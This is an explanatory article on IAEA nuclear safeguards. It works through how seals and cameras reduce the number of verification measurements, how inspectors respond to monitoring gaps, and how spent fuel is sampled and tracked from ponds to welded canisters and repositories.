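With 62 measurements, the inspectors reach their target even if the seals and cameras are worthless. With 7, an optimistic estimate of how well the seals and cameras work can lower the detection probability from 0.90 to 0.37 without anyone noticing, because a store with a hidden theft would look as normal as one without. Taking 21 measurements seems a reasonable compromise when inspectors trust the equipment but have no tests to support that trust, because they would still catch a thief slightly more than half the time if the seals and cameras failed completely.

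### What the agency's rules require

The agency has long set its inspection requirements in a document called the Safeguards Criteria, rather than leaving each inspector to estimate q. Larrimore's *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* describes how the document came about. Jon Jennekens, who took charge of the safeguards department in 1987, wanted inspectors to apply the same standards around the world. A project team, with Larrimore as technical secretary, spent three years on the Criteria, and the agency introduced them in 1991. They specified the activities that the agency considered necessary to meet its obligations and draw its conclusions.

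The agency first adopted the Criteria for five years but has kept using them. Larrimore wrote that they still apply in, for example, states whose agreements cover only particular items. He reported that critics thought them too prescriptive and inflexible, and he rejected that criticism, though he was defending his own work.

Larrimore listed dual C/S among the procedures that had worked well in the first two years. The agency took longer than it had expected to introduce others, such as randomly choosing which domestic transfers of material to verify. By 1996 it had also refined the Criteria on dual C/S based on experience.

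These accounts don't specify how many sealed containers the inspectors remeasure after an acceptable result. The chapter on containment and surveillance in the IAEA's 2001 glossary gives no percentage for single or dual C/S, and it is unclear whether the agency has published the levels elsewhere. The 7 and 21 measurements in the example correspond to the low and medium verification levels, but they are illustrations, not the agency's rule for sealed containers.

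A fixed rule avoids the inconsistency that can arise when inspectors estimate q separately for each store. If one inspector judged the seals in one country to be worth 0.875 and another judged the same type of seal in a second country to be worth 0.5, the second country would face more than six times as many measurements, and its government would want an explanation. Larrimore recalled that states with large nuclear programmes already felt that the agency inspected them too much. But a fixed rule can give the same credit to a well-tested seal and to an old one with a known weakness.

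US rules also allow plants to rely on an earlier measurement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item monitoring* regulation covers individually identified items of the most weapons-usable material. It applies once the plant has measured an item and had the measurement independently confirmed. The item must also have a tamper-indicating seal, be in a protected store or be in a form in which any removal would be obvious. The plant then has to verify the presence of such items "on a statistical sampling basis" (CustomsMobile's copy of *Item monitoring*), rather than check every one. But the plant is checking its own material, while an IAEA inspector has to allow for the possibility that the operator has stolen some.

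### Why inspectors keep measuring a few containers

Inspectors have good reasons to keep measuring even after q reaches 0.9, when the formula no longer requires it. A few measurements at each visit reveal thefts from before the sealing and limit the damage if the inspectors have overestimated q.

Confidence in the seals should also decline with time. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* (2014), a paper by researchers from Purdue University and two US national laboratories, described confidence in continuity of knowledge as depending on factors including the time since the measurement, what inspectors know about how the system can fail, and the number and type of data collections. For example, if the seals and cameras have a 5 per cent chance each year of failing without anyone noticing, and the years are independent, the chance of no such failure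 is 0.95 after one year but only 0.60 after ten.

Repeated visits also raise the chance that small samples will detect a theft. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Quantifying Late Detection in MC&A for Item Inventories*, a training module on material control and accountancy (MC&A), teaches how to calculate the probability of detecting an insider's theft in one inventory and over several. Suppose a thief has beaten the seals and cameras and left 10 containers empty. A fresh sample of 7 has a 0.787 probability of missing all 10, so the probability that five yearly samples all miss them is 0.787^5, or about 0.30. The inspectors therefore have a probability of about 0.70 of finding the theft by the fifth visit.

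Measuring 35 containers in a single visit would give nearly the same probability of finding the theft, 0.72. The probabilities differ slightly because the inspectors will sometimes measure the same container in more than one year. They could avoid repeats, but then a thief who had watched them would know which containers they would not measure again and would empty those.

Five small samples find the theft much later than one large one. The probability of finding it is 0.21 at the first visit after the theft and reaches 0.51 by the third. Inspectors would need 4.7 visits on average, so with yearly visits they would probably take several years to find the theft. SAGSI estimated that a state would need one to three weeks to convert plutonium oxide into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive, so these later samples can't give warning in time. They may still expose the theft eventually, which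 could deter a thief, and they correct the agency's understanding of the store.

The seals and cameras account for most of the chance of detecting a theft early. If q is 0.875 and the inspectors measure 7 containers a year, they have a 0.90 probability of finding a new theft at the next visit and a 0.96 probability of finding it by the fifth. Nearly all of that increase comes from the measurements, because a forged seal that has passed one check will probably pass the next.

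### Smaller samples, fewer visits and the effort saved

Seals and cameras can save work by reducing the number of measurements at each visit or the number of visits. The sample-size formula gives only the number of measurements. How often inspectors must visit depends mainly on how soon they need to discover a theft.

SAGSI recommended that this detection time be of the same order of magnitude as the conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. It estimated conversion times of 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, and about a year for low enriched uranium. According to Argonne National Laboratory, the agency must verify at least every three months that nobody has diverted spent fuel.

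Yearly visits would therefore be too infrequent for a store of plutonium oxide. If inspectors visited every month and measured 62 containers each time, they would make 744 measurements a year. If they measured 62 containers at one visit and 7 at each of the other eleven, they would make 139. The smaller samples save 605 measurements a year, but the inspectors still have to make twelve visits.

To make fewer journeys, the agency needs seal and camera data that it can review remotely. If staff in Vienna reviewed the data every month and inspectors visited only once a year, to measure 62 containers, the inspectors would make eleven fewer journeys a year. Between visits, the chance of discovering a theft would be q alone, because no one would be taking measurements. If the estimated q of 0.875 is right, that chance is only slightly lower than the 0.90 from monthly visits with 7 measurements each.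 If q is really 0.5, the agency would miss half of all thefts until the annual visit.

Nuclear Engineering International describes the saving as a limit on how often inspectors have to verify the accounts. The IAEA expects remote monitoring to reduce inspection effort and improve planning. Richter thought remote transmission might help most in large countries with material in many places, where inspectors spend a lot of time travelling.

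Inspectors still have to visit sites that have remote monitoring. The Argonne report says they confirm that nobody has tampered with the equipment, examine the operator's records, and verify transfers and the facility's design. In March 2011 the agency had 258 systems capable of remote monitoring in 20 countries, including 150 surveillance systems with 569 cameras.

The Argonne report also describes the equipment at Embalse, a nuclear power plant in Argentina, where the operator moves spent fuel from a pool to concrete silos. Neutron detectors and a camera track each transport flask, and gamma detectors on the silos confirm that the fuel has gone in. The operator sends the agency a weekly declaration. Inspectors come for a week every 45 days to compare the declarations with the data, and they make unannounced visits. Without this equipment, an inspector would have to be there constantly to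 watch the transfers. The announced visits take up about 16 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't include unannounced visits or maintenance, or account for the number of inspectors.

This comparison is about as close as the published descriptions come to measuring the saving. The Argonne report states that remote monitoring requires less inspection effort than the agency otherwise applies, and that the agency reviews the requirement every year, aiming to reduce it further. Neither the report nor Richter's remarks on remote transmission give the number of inspection days saved.

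The equipment also takes work. The Argonne report lists installation, maintenance, repair, replacement, integrity checks, and data retrieval and review, and recommends that the agency always assess whether C/S is worth its cost. Suppose that in the store of 300 containers, a measurement takes 30 minutes, a seal check 3 minutes and the review of the recordings an hour. Measuring 62 containers takes 31 hours. Checking 62 seals, reviewing the recordings and measuring 7 containers takes less than 8 hours. If the inspectors check all 300 seals, the total rises to 19.5 hours, which roughly halves the saving.

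If each measurement took only 5 minutes, the 62 measurements would take just over 5 hours, and the alternative with 62 seal checks would save about half an hour. A single camera repair could take longer than that. Seals and cameras save the most effort at stores where measurements are slow and the operator rarely moves anything.

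## When a seal breaks or a camera stops

Inspectors can measure a small sample only if the seals and cameras worked throughout the interval. A C/S gap is a period or place for which the seals and cameras gave no valid evidence. The gap breaks continuity of knowledge for the containers it affects, so inspectors must identify those containers and measure enough of them to restore confidence.

Many gaps have ordinary causes. In guidance for states, IAEA (2014) described seal failure as a common cause of anomalies and warned that inspectors may then have to re-establish the inventory, which is slow and costly. Staff can unplug a camera cabinet by accident, and builders can hang plastic sheeting in front of a lens. In *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors*, Houston, Bogetic and colleagues (2023) also list power loss, damage from radiation or the environment, and deliberate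 attack as causes.

### From the first report to the new seals

The operator has to report the problem. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the IAEA expects notice "by the fastest means available" when anyone has compromised a seal or camera or may need to, for example by cutting a seal to reach a water leak before it causes electrical damage. The 2014 guidance recommends a standing procedure for such cases, with a single email to both the state's safeguards authority and the IAEA.

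Prompt reporting shortens the period in which someone could have tampered with a container unnoticed. If staff break a passive seal on Monday and report it at once, and inspectors arrive on Thursday, that period is three days. If nobody reports the break, it may extend back to the inspectors' last check.

Where equipment sends data to Vienna, the agency may notice a fault first. According to the IAEA guidance, if the daily state-of-health data do not arrive, the agency immediately asks the state authority to have the server reset or the cables checked. The operator looks at the server's screen and lights, resets it if necessary, and then checks the modem and cables. A reset fixes most problems. The agency then confirms that the data are arriving again.

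Data can be missing without a C/S gap, because the equipment stores its data during a communications failure and sends them when the connection returns. Inspectors lose only the early warning if the camera kept recording. A camera that loses power takes no pictures, so there is nothing to recover from the outage.

Inspectors then have to keep the gap from growing while they investigate. They can put temporary seals on the doors or containers straight away, even before they know what is inside. The guidance describes a similar step at a site where nobody had the key to a building inspectors wanted to enter. The agency sealed every possible entrance overnight, and inspectors went in the next day.

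Next they establish the cause by comparing the seal's log, the operator's maintenance records and any surviving pictures, and by examining the damaged device for signs of tampering. From the cause they can tell whether the same fault could have affected other devices and how to prevent it from happening again, but not what happened to the containers. Even if a lightning strike explains why a camera lost power, the containers were unwatched during the outage, just as they would have been if somebody had cut the cable.

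To decide which containers a gap affects, inspectors work out when it started and ended and what area it covers. It starts at the last evidence they can trust and ends when they restore control. If a camera recorded until Friday but somebody opened its housing on Wednesday, inspectors can't rely on the pictures from the last two days. They use the surviving evidence to limit the area. A broken seal on one container puts only that container in doubt, but a broken seal on the room's only door puts every container inside in doubt unless it has its own intact seal.

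Inspectors turn to the material only after that. The IAEA says a C/S anomaly "does not necessarily indicate that material has been removed", so inspectors should not accuse the operator because a seal is broken. They also should not accept a convincing explanation in place of a measurement.

Measurements are more conclusive the more precisely inspectors can tell which containers an anomaly affects. If 10 container seals are broken, inspectors can measure those 10 containers and find out whether they are empty. If the whole room went unrecorded for a month, they have to measure a sample, which leaves some chance of missing a theft.

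Finally, inspectors attach new seals, record their identities and restart the cameras. The new measurements become the baseline for later visits and give inspectors a second chance to find a theft from before the original sealing. If 10 containers were already empty at that sealing, the probability that two independent samples of 62 would both include none of them is 0.095², or about 0.009.

### A gap that affects the whole store

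Suppose a flood cuts the power to every camera in the store of 300 containers, and staff have to break all the seals to move the containers. Inspectors then have no valid evidence from the seals or cameras, so the C/S detection probability, q, is zero and the sample goes from 7 containers back up to 62. The inspection takes longer, but inspectors can still reach their target.

If the containers have both seals and camera coverage, a failure may remove only one of them. Inspectors then use the sample size for the one that still works. In the earlier example, that was 45 containers with the seals alone and 27 with the camera alone, instead of the full 62.

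With the times assumed earlier, a normal visit takes 7.6 hours. A gap across the whole store adds 55 measurements, or 27.5 hours. If this happened at one visit in five, the average visit would take about 13 hours, less than half the 31 hours that inspectors would need without seals or cameras. The average would reach 31 hours only if inspectors found such a gap at about 85 per cent of visits. These figures leave out repairs and any second journey by inspectors who had planned for one day on site.

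### Dividing the store into sealed bays

A store can limit how many containers a failure puts in doubt by keeping them in separate compartments. Suppose the 300 containers stand in six bays of 50, each with its own walls and door seal. If one seal breaks, only the 50 containers in that bay are in doubt.

If all 10 emptied containers are in that bay, it has 10 defects among its 50 containers. The sample-size formula gives 50 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)), or 10.3, so inspectors measure 11. The exact probability that they include at least one emptied container is 0.94. For the 250 containers behind intact seals, a q of 0.875 requires 6 measurements. The total is 17, compared with 62 if all the containers had been in one sealed room.

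The 0.94 detection probability applies only if the whole theft took place in the failed bay. If a state emptied five containers in that bay and five in the others, the 11 measurements would find an emptied container with a probability of only 0.73. The seals on the other bays have to provide the rest of the detection probability, because the measurements don't cover those bays.

The table gives the result for several ways of dividing the theft. The last column gives the minimum probability that the intact seals will reveal thefts from their own bays, for an overall detection probability of 0.9.

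| Emptied in the failed bay | Emptied in the other five bays | Chance that the 11 measurements find one | Chance that all 17 measurements find one | q needed from the other seals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.87 |

If the other seals have a q of 0.875, the 17 measurements are enough for every row, but barely enough for the last. The plan saves 45 measurements because it relies on those seals. If their q is only 0.5, a state that takes five containers from each side has a 0.12 chance of escaping detection, and one that takes none from the failed bay has a 0.39 chance. Inspectors who doubt the remaining seals should draw 62 from the whole store, because a sample from all 300 containers works equally well however the state divides the theft.

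A state that could open every seal without leaving a trace would have no reason to steal from the failed bay, where inspectors are about to measure more containers. Splitting the theft between the failed bay and sealed ones makes more sense if each seal the state opens adds to its risk of being caught, because taking some containers from the failed bay means opening fewer seals.

Failures in one bay also have to be independent of failures in the others. A shared power supply, or a weakness common to all six door seals, can turn a gap in one bay into a gap across the store.

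Smaller bays further limit how much a thief could take during a gap. With 60 bays of 5 containers, each container holding 0.8 kg of plutonium, a broken door seal would expose at most 4 kg, half the amount of concern. A thief would have to enter another bay to get the rest. But inspectors would have to check 60 door seals instead of 6, which at 3 minutes each would take 3 hours instead of 18 minutes, and the operator would have to build and work around many more walls.

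### A gap that nobody notices

Inspectors measure more containers only if they know that something went wrong. They may not notice when a thief replaces a seal with a good copy, feeds old pictures into a recorder or uses a door that no camera covers. They then measure 7 containers as planned and have only a 0.21 chance of finding the theft, though a plan with no measurements would give them no chance.

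The same failure can therefore have very different consequences, depending on whether it leaves a trace. If a camera stops and reports the fault, inspectors take 62 measurements and have a detection probability of 0.905. If it keeps sending convincing but false pictures, they take only the 7 measurements they would have made anyway. An operator who damages a seal by accident has good reason to report it, but a state hiding a theft will prefer a failure that looks like normal operation.

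Inspectors can combine the two cases to judge the whole plan. The formula that links q to the sample size counts a theft as detected once the seals or cameras have revealed it. That is reasonable if the evidence identifies the opened containers, but often it shows only that somebody could have entered the store. Suppose that the equipment has a 0.875 probability of giving such a general warning and that inspectors respond by measuring 62 containers. The overall detection probability is then:

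0.875 × 0.905 + 0.125 × 0.213 = 0.82

The plan falls short of a 0.9 chance of detection because the follow-up sample can also miss the theft. To reach 0.9 with the same equipment, inspectors would have to measure about 140 containers after every general warning. If the seals show exactly which containers were opened, inspectors need to measure only those.

This is a reason to seal individual containers as well as the door, despite the extra seals to check, and to decide the size of the follow-up sample when choosing the routine sample. Inspectors who measure 7 containers because they rely on seals to reveal tampering have to be ready to measure many more if a seal breaks.

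### How long the gap lasted

A gap in the recording matters only if somebody could have used it. In the earlier example, moving a container from its shelf to the door took at least 12 minutes, so if the lights fail for 5 minutes, a camera that works before and after the failure should still record part of any move. Inspectors can note the fault and keep the sample at 7, provided that a thief had nowhere in the room to hide a container and remove it later.

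If the lights fail for 40 minutes, a thief who moves one container at a time could take at most 3, or 2.4 kg of plutonium. To get a significant quantity, the thief would still have to take 7 more containers while the equipment was working. For a 0.9 probability of detecting a theft of just 3 containers, inspectors would have to measure 161, compared with 62 for a theft of 10.

Inspectors can't dismiss each short gap separately, however, because four 40-minute failures in one year would give a thief time to take 12 containers. They should add up the time lost since the last full check and estimate how much a thief could have moved in that total time. They should base the estimate on the fastest plausible method, such as two crews working at once or emptying containers on the spot, rather than on the operator's normal pace.

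With an active seal, inspectors can read from the log how long monitoring was interrupted. If they find a broken passive seal that nobody reported, they have to assume someone had enough time to remove everything inside.

### Who could have caused the gap

Even when equipment fails at random, the date of a theft isn't random, because the thief chooses it. Suppose again that the seals have a 0.5 probability of revealing a theft and the camera 0.75, and that the camera stops for 80 days of a 365-day interval. If the date of the theft were unrelated to the failure, there would be a 0.22 chance that it fell within those 80 days. The average probability over the year that the seals or camera would reveal the theft, q, would be about 0.79, and inspectors would measure 22 containers.

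If the state could have caused the failure or known about it while it lasted, it would have timed the theft for those 80 days. The camera then contributes nothing, so q falls to 0.5 and inspectors have to measure 45 containers. They should use this larger number whenever the state could have caused the gap, even without evidence that it did.

That condition covers many cases, because the state or its operator usually controls the building's power, lights, cranes and maintenance schedule. A fault inside a sealed camera housing with its own battery is harder for the operator to cause. Inspectors may treat such a fault as random if the housing shows no sign of tampering and the operator could not have known the camera had stopped.

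The agency can make it harder to create a gap. The IAEA guidance lists duplicate sensors and data-collection units, batteries on each unit and uninterruptible power supplies. It also describes operators who store spare parts on site under an agency seal, so that repairs do not have to wait for a shipment. The agency, the state and the operator can also agree in advance how long a power cut may last, or how dim the lights may become, before the operator has to give notice or put in extra lighting.

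Frequent false alarms can weaken the response. If a store has had 20 lighting failures and every follow-up sample has been clean, the inspectors will be tempted to accept the next explanation and measure less. If they measure 21 containers instead of 62, their chance of finding a theft hidden by that failure falls from 0.905 to 0.52. A state that understood this could cause harmless failures for years before using one to hide a theft.

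The 20 clean results don't justify the smaller sample, because the state chooses which failure to exploit. Inspectors should remove the cause of the alarms, for example by putting the lights on a backup power supply or replacing a seal that breaks in cold weather. If the alarms continue, the agency should leave that device out of its calculation and plan larger samples for every visit. This takes more work than ignoring the alarms, but the state then gains nothing by causing alarms until inspectors ignore them.

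### What inspectors can still recover

The 62 measurements restore confidence because the containers are still in the store. Inspectors don't need to know what happened during the gap if they can show that the declared material is still there. But they do have to make sure the operator hasn't borrowed containers from another store to fill the shelves, which they can do by checking identities and inspecting both stores at the same time.

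An example in the IAEA guidance shows the advantage of measuring material that is still on site. During an inventory check at a large plant, inspectors lost almost two days of saved measurements, probably because of a computer virus. They drew a new sample and the operator began bringing the items back for measurement. The crane system then broke down and staff moved samples by hand, but the inspectors still finished on time.

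Production and movement during a gap are harder to check than a stock that stays in place. Suppose a plant fills 5 containers a day and a camera counts them as they leave the production line. The camera stops for 80 days, during which the plant fills 400 containers, but the operator declares only 390 and puts those 390 on the shelves with the correct contents.

Inspectors could measure all 390 without finding a defect, because the 10 missing containers were never on the list they sampled from. The formula assumes that the operator has declared every container, so it gives the chance of finding a false one on that list but doesn't cover containers the operator left out.

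Instead, inspectors have to estimate how much the plant produced. They can compare the raw material that went in with the waste and product that came out, and check the operating records. If this estimate is accurate to within 3 per cent, the uncertainty is 12 containers for 80 days of production, more than the 10 the thief needs, but only 1.5 containers for a 10-day gap. At this rate of production, it would reach 10 containers after about 67 days, so the agency would need to repair the camera well before then.

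A rule that keeps products on site for a fixed time can help inspectors check declared production. Under the IAEA arrangements for short-notice and unannounced inspections, the operator reports items such as uranium cylinders or fuel assemblies and holds them for an agreed period before moving them. If the operator holds each container for five days and the agency repairs a failed camera within four, inspectors who arrive in time can still measure every container declared while the camera was down. The rule does not help them find containers that the operator never reported.

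Records from another source can also help. Houston and colleagues proposed a neutrino detector that would stand outside a reactor site and count particles that the operator cannot block. A drop in the count could indicate that a reactor had shut down or reduced power while a camera was not working. But their work is a design study based on earlier experiments. The detector would also measure only the combined power of all the reactors on the site and could not locate any fuel.

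From February 2021, interrupted monitoring limited the agency's knowledge of Iran's production of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium concentrate, according to IAEA (2023). Even if inspectors later count every machine or drum the operator shows them, they can't tell from that count alone how many others the operator made.

Sometimes an operator moves existing material out of inspectors' reach during a gap in monitoring. The IAEA guidance warns that transferring spent fuel to dry storage while the agency's equipment is not working may create an anomaly that nobody can resolve, because inspectors may no longer be able to measure the fuel even if it is all there.

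## Items that cannot be opened and measured again

Inspectors depend most heavily on seals and cameras for spent reactor fuel. Once an operator has packed the fuel into a thick-walled cask or buried it in a repository, inspectors normally don't measure any of it at later visits. They rely entirely on the baseline verification and on seal checks and camera footage since then.

A mistake in the baseline matters much more when items cannot be measured again. In the store of 300 containers, small samples at later visits could still find a theft that the first visit had missed. Closed casks cannot be sampled later, so if the last measurement had a 0.9 chance of revealing a theft, the 0.1 chance of missing it is permanent. Only the seals and cameras can reveal a later theft, so their detection probability, q, has to reach 0.9 on its own.

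Argonne National Laboratory, citing IAEA figures from 2011, put the plutonium in safeguarded reactor cores and spent fuel at 136,744 significant quantities, over 75 per cent of all safeguarded material counted in that unit.

### Why spent fuel becomes difficult to access

A fuel assembly is a bundle of pins, which are thin tubes filled with fuel pellets. When an assembly leaves the reactor, the operator puts it in a pond, where the water cools it and absorbs its radiation. Inspectors can look down at the assemblies through the water and measure them there.

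Ponds fill up, so operators move older fuel into dry storage. They load assemblies into a metal canister, seal it and place it inside a metal or concrete shell. According to Argonne, newer designs hold up to 33 assemblies from a pressurised water reactor or 61 from a boiling water reactor, the two common reactor types. The shell protects workers from radiation but also blocks most of the signal an inspector would want to measure.

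If each boiling water assembly contains 2 kg of plutonium, a cask of 61 holds 122 kg, or about 15 significant quantities. A thief would need only 4 assemblies to take one significant quantity, and could get them all from one cask. D is therefore 1, and inspectors who wanted a 0.9 detection probability for a store of 40 casks would have to open 36 of them.

Fuel is even harder to remeasure in a repository, where the operator lowers it several hundred metres underground, packs clay or rock around it and eventually closes the tunnels. Finch, Chernikova and colleagues wrote in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal* that repeating the final measurement is not feasible once the repository is closed, which leads to an unprecedented reliance on continuity of knowledge.

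The IAEA therefore sets its strictest requirements before inspectors lose access. It requires a sampling plan with a high probability of detecting a diversion, according to Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*. If an assembly is hard to take apart without leaving obvious traces, as when it is welded, inspectors only have to check for gross defects. Otherwise they have to look for missing pins. After the measurement, the IAEA requires dual C/S, meaning two independent devices on each plausible removal path, according to Haddal, Finch and colleagues (2018), in *Maintaining Continuity of Knowledge on Nuclear Waste Destined for Geological Repositories*.

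### Choosing the last sample in the pond

Krieger and colleagues asked how inspectors could reach a required detection probability for a pond while using their slowest instrument as little as possible. They considered three IAEA-approved instruments.

Two of the three instruments are cameras that inspectors point from above the pond to view Cerenkov light, the glow that spent fuel produces in water. With the Improved Cerenkov Viewing Device (ICVD), an inspector decides on the spot whether an object is spent fuel. The Digital Cerenkov Viewing Device (DCVD) records an image for software to analyse. The third instrument, Passive Gamma Emission Tomography (PGET), is an underwater ring. The operator lifts an assembly into the ring, where rotating detectors measure the gamma rays from its pins.

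| Instrument | Smallest removal it detects | Time per assembly, experienced inspector |
|---|---|---|
| ICVD | All the pins | 3 seconds |
| DCVD | 30 per cent of the pins | 1 minute |
| PGET | A single pin | 7 minutes, including 2 to place the assembly |

The main example is a pond of 2,500 boiling water assemblies, each with 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium, so a significant quantity is 384 pins. A thief could take one pin from each of 384 assemblies, 28 pins from each of 14, 95 pins from each of 5, or all 96 pins from each of 4.

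Inspectors build the plan from the most precise instrument downwards. Only PGET detects a removal of up to 28 pins, and a thief who stays within that range must disturb at least 14 assemblies. To find one of 14 with a probability of 0.9, inspectors need 379 PGET measurements. For removals of 29 pins or more, the DCVD also works, but the thief may disturb only 5 assemblies. Finding one of 5 takes 922 measurements with either instrument, so inspectors add 543 with the DCVD. If the thief empties 4 assemblies completely, the required total rises to 1,094, and inspectors make the last 172 measurements with the quick ICVD.

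| Pond | Detection probability | ICVD | DCVD | PGET | Measuring time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 boiling water assemblies | 0.5 | 74 | 203 | 121 | 17 hours |
| 2,500 boiling water assemblies | 0.9 | 172 | 543 | 379 | 53 hours |
| 500 pressurised water assemblies | 0.5 | 0 | 170 | 80 | 12 hours |
| 500 pressurised water assemblies | 0.9 | 0 | 231 | 219 | 29 hours |

The pressurised water assemblies in the example contain 9 kg of plutonium each, so a thief needs only one, and inspectors must measure 450 of the 500 to have a 0.9 probability of detecting the theft. The plan excludes the ICVD because a thief could leave a single pin in the assembly, take the other 249 and still have enough plutonium.

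Krieger and colleagues called the 53 hours unrealistic and warned that the plan might not be feasible in practice. The estimate is also somewhat low. They reported that experienced inspectors had recently needed about 2 minutes for each DCVD measurement instead of 1, which would raise the total to about 62 hours. PGET accounts for 44 of the original 53 hours.

More quick measurements can't make up for too few slow ones. In a pond of 2,000 assemblies with 4 kg of plutonium each, 20 PGET measurements and an ICVD check of all the others would give a detection probability of only about 0.03, since a thief could leave one pin in each assembly. Adding a mid-range instrument, the DCVD, helps far more. With only the ICVD and PGET, inspectors would need 1,072 PGET measurements to reach a probability of 0.9, and all the work would take about 125 hours. Replacing the ICVD with the DCVD would reduce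 this to 560 PGET measurements and about 79 hours in total.

The 0.5 plan for the large pond takes a third as long as the 0.9 plan. That might be a sensible compromise for small containers, because later samples could find what the first one missed. But for fuel about to go into casks, it would leave half of all earlier thefts hidden until somebody opened the casks.

Inspectors could instead spread the 0.9 plan over the cask loadings. The 2,500 assemblies would fill 41 casks, so the 53 hours come to about 1.3 hours per cask. The operator has to lift each assembly anyway, and inspectors would no longer need to keep a measurement valid for years while the fuel sat in the pond. But inspectors or an unattended instrument would have to be present at all 41 loadings.

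The sample sizes depend on strong assumptions. Krieger and colleagues treated each instrument as certain to detect a removal above its threshold and certain to miss anything smaller. They took the thresholds from field trials. They did not consider dummy pins that give off a signal similar to that of spent fuel. A state able to make such pins could defeat even the PGET measurements.

They also assumed that a thief takes the same number of pins from every disturbed assembly. In one test, they had the thief take 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of 10. A plan designed for a detection probability of 0.5 then reached 0.91 if inspectors chose the PGET sample first and 0.85 if they chose the DCVD sample first. The researchers left open whether uneven thefts always raise the detection probability.

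A thief can lower the chance of detection by stealing from two strata at once. For a pond with 217 assemblies of one kind and 297 of another, Krieger and colleagues found a sampling plan with a 0.9 probability of detecting a theft from either stratum alone. The probability fell to 0.881 when the thief took 2 kg from the first stratum and 6 kg from the second. Adding 14 measurements across the two strata restored it to 0.9 for all the splits they had listed, though a split they checked later still gave 0.898. Inspectors who divide a store into strata therefore need slightly larger samples than calculations for each stratum alone suggest.

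### From the pond to the welded canister

After the last measurement, the fuel may go to an encapsulation plant, where the operator moves it from transport casks into disposal canisters. The canisters then go to the repository and often wait in a buffer store before going underground. Somebody must be able to account for the fuel at each step.

As with the ways out of a store, inspectors have to plan for the q of the weakest step. But accidental failures add up along the route. If the equipment has a 0.98 chance of working properly at each of four steps, it has about a 0.92 chance of working at all four, so about one consignment in 13 would arrive with a gap.

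Transport needs seals that the operator can handle, because fuel may move every day and an inspector can't attend each time. Finch and colleagues expected operators to attach and remove the seals themselves, which was not then the practice. Haddal and colleagues warned that if the IAEA doesn't check the seal at either end of the trip, it can't rule out that the operator used it fraudulently. They described an IAEA proposal to let casks accumulate in an interim store, where an inspector checks the seals before the operator removes them.

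The two papers differ on how much protection transport needs. Finch and colleagues thought that casks of spent fuel might need two independent seals, because measuring the fuel again is almost impossible. Haddal and colleagues studied drums of plutonium waste, which inspectors could still measure on arrival, and concluded that a single seal, camera or neutron detector might be enough. Both groups reasoned that a second device is worth its cost when inspectors have no later chance to correct a failure of the first.

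Finch and colleagues had in mind the battery-powered neutron detector already used on transport flasks in Argentina. It can collect data for more than eight weeks without service. They considered neutrons the most suitable signal for loaded casks because little gamma radiation gets through the shielding.

The encapsulation plant is the last place where inspectors can observe individual assemblies. Finch and colleagues expected fairly standard equipment there, mainly cameras and radiation monitors. Cameras inside the shielded cell would have to withstand the radiation, and the plant would need spares in place because nobody can walk in to repair a broken one. Inspectors do not have to measure the fuel again at the plant if it has been under successful dual C/S since an earlier measurement at the reactor.

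The IAEA's near-real-time system checks the operator's declarations against data from the safeguards equipment before welding begins. To be useful, the comparison would have to cover which assemblies went into the canister and whether the devices worked without a break since the last measurement. A mismatch found before welding is relatively easy to resolve because the fuel is still in the cell and the canister is open.

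Inspectors would have to review the data quickly. A plant that filled 60 canisters a year would finish one about every six days. If inspectors reviewed the data only every 45 days, as at the Embalse plant in Argentina, seven canisters could be welded shut, and some of them buried, before anyone noticed a fault. The system also has to avoid false alarms. If one canister in 100 failed the comparison for harmless reasons, the plant would stop about once every 20 months. If one in ten did, it would stop six times a year, and the operator would press the agency to accept explanations instead of measurements.

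### Telling one canister from another

Once the canister is welded, inspectors need to know that the one arriving at the repository is the one that left the plant. Finch and colleagues warned that marking the outer surface, for example by engraving a serial number, could start corrosion in a container meant to last for a very long time. Weight, temperature and radiation are poor substitutes for a serial number, because operators try to load canisters evenly and many will be nearly identical.

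One alternative is to cut a pattern of grooves into the inner surface of the copper lid before welding. An ultrasonic probe reads the pattern through the metal as it moves around the lid. The weld adds a random pattern, which makes the canister harder to copy. Finch and colleagues estimated that each reading would take 5 minutes and that two scanners, one at the plant and one at the repository, would cost €20,000. At 60 canisters a year, reading each one at both sites would take about 10 hours a year. But researchers had demonstrated the method only in a laboratory, and the probe needs water or a similar medium between it and the lid.

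Another laboratory method places a tungsten insert with a coded pattern of holes under the copper lid. A gamma detector outside reads the code from the radiation passing through the holes, but the signal weakens as the fuel decays. Researchers also built a prototype tag of reflective mineral particles scattered at random in clear glue. It is easy to use, but Finch and colleagues were unsure it would last as long as a repository operates.

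Like an intact seal, a correct identity does not show what is inside the canister.

### Plutonium waste at a US repository

Haddal and colleagues worked through the same chain for a different material, plutonium waste shipped from the Savannah River Site in South Carolina to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository 2,150 feet (about 655 metres) underground in New Mexico. The study identifies measures that could apply at similar sites under IAEA safeguards, but does not describe safeguards in force at WIPP.

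Workers mix the plutonium with other material and pack it into drums, and up to 14 drums go into one shipping container. They check the drums' numbers, lids and external radiation, but WIPP's packaging procedures do not require them to measure the contents. Safeguards inspectors would therefore have to add a baseline verification of the contents.

The vacuum inside the shipping container can act as a seal, though its designers did not intend it to. Workers pump air out of the container and measure the pressure before departure, and staff at WIPP measure it again on arrival. Haddal and colleagues knew of no facility along the route able to open the container or restore the vacuum, so an unchanged reading is evidence that it stayed closed. That evidence is more convincing against thieves on the road than against a state, which could bring its own pump. Haddal and colleagues expected that the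 IAEA might also want a seal, a camera or a radiation monitor.

If the vacuum or the seal failed, staff would set the drums aside under surveillance until inspectors could measure them. This works only if the site has a separate storage area for them and nobody sends them underground in the meantime.

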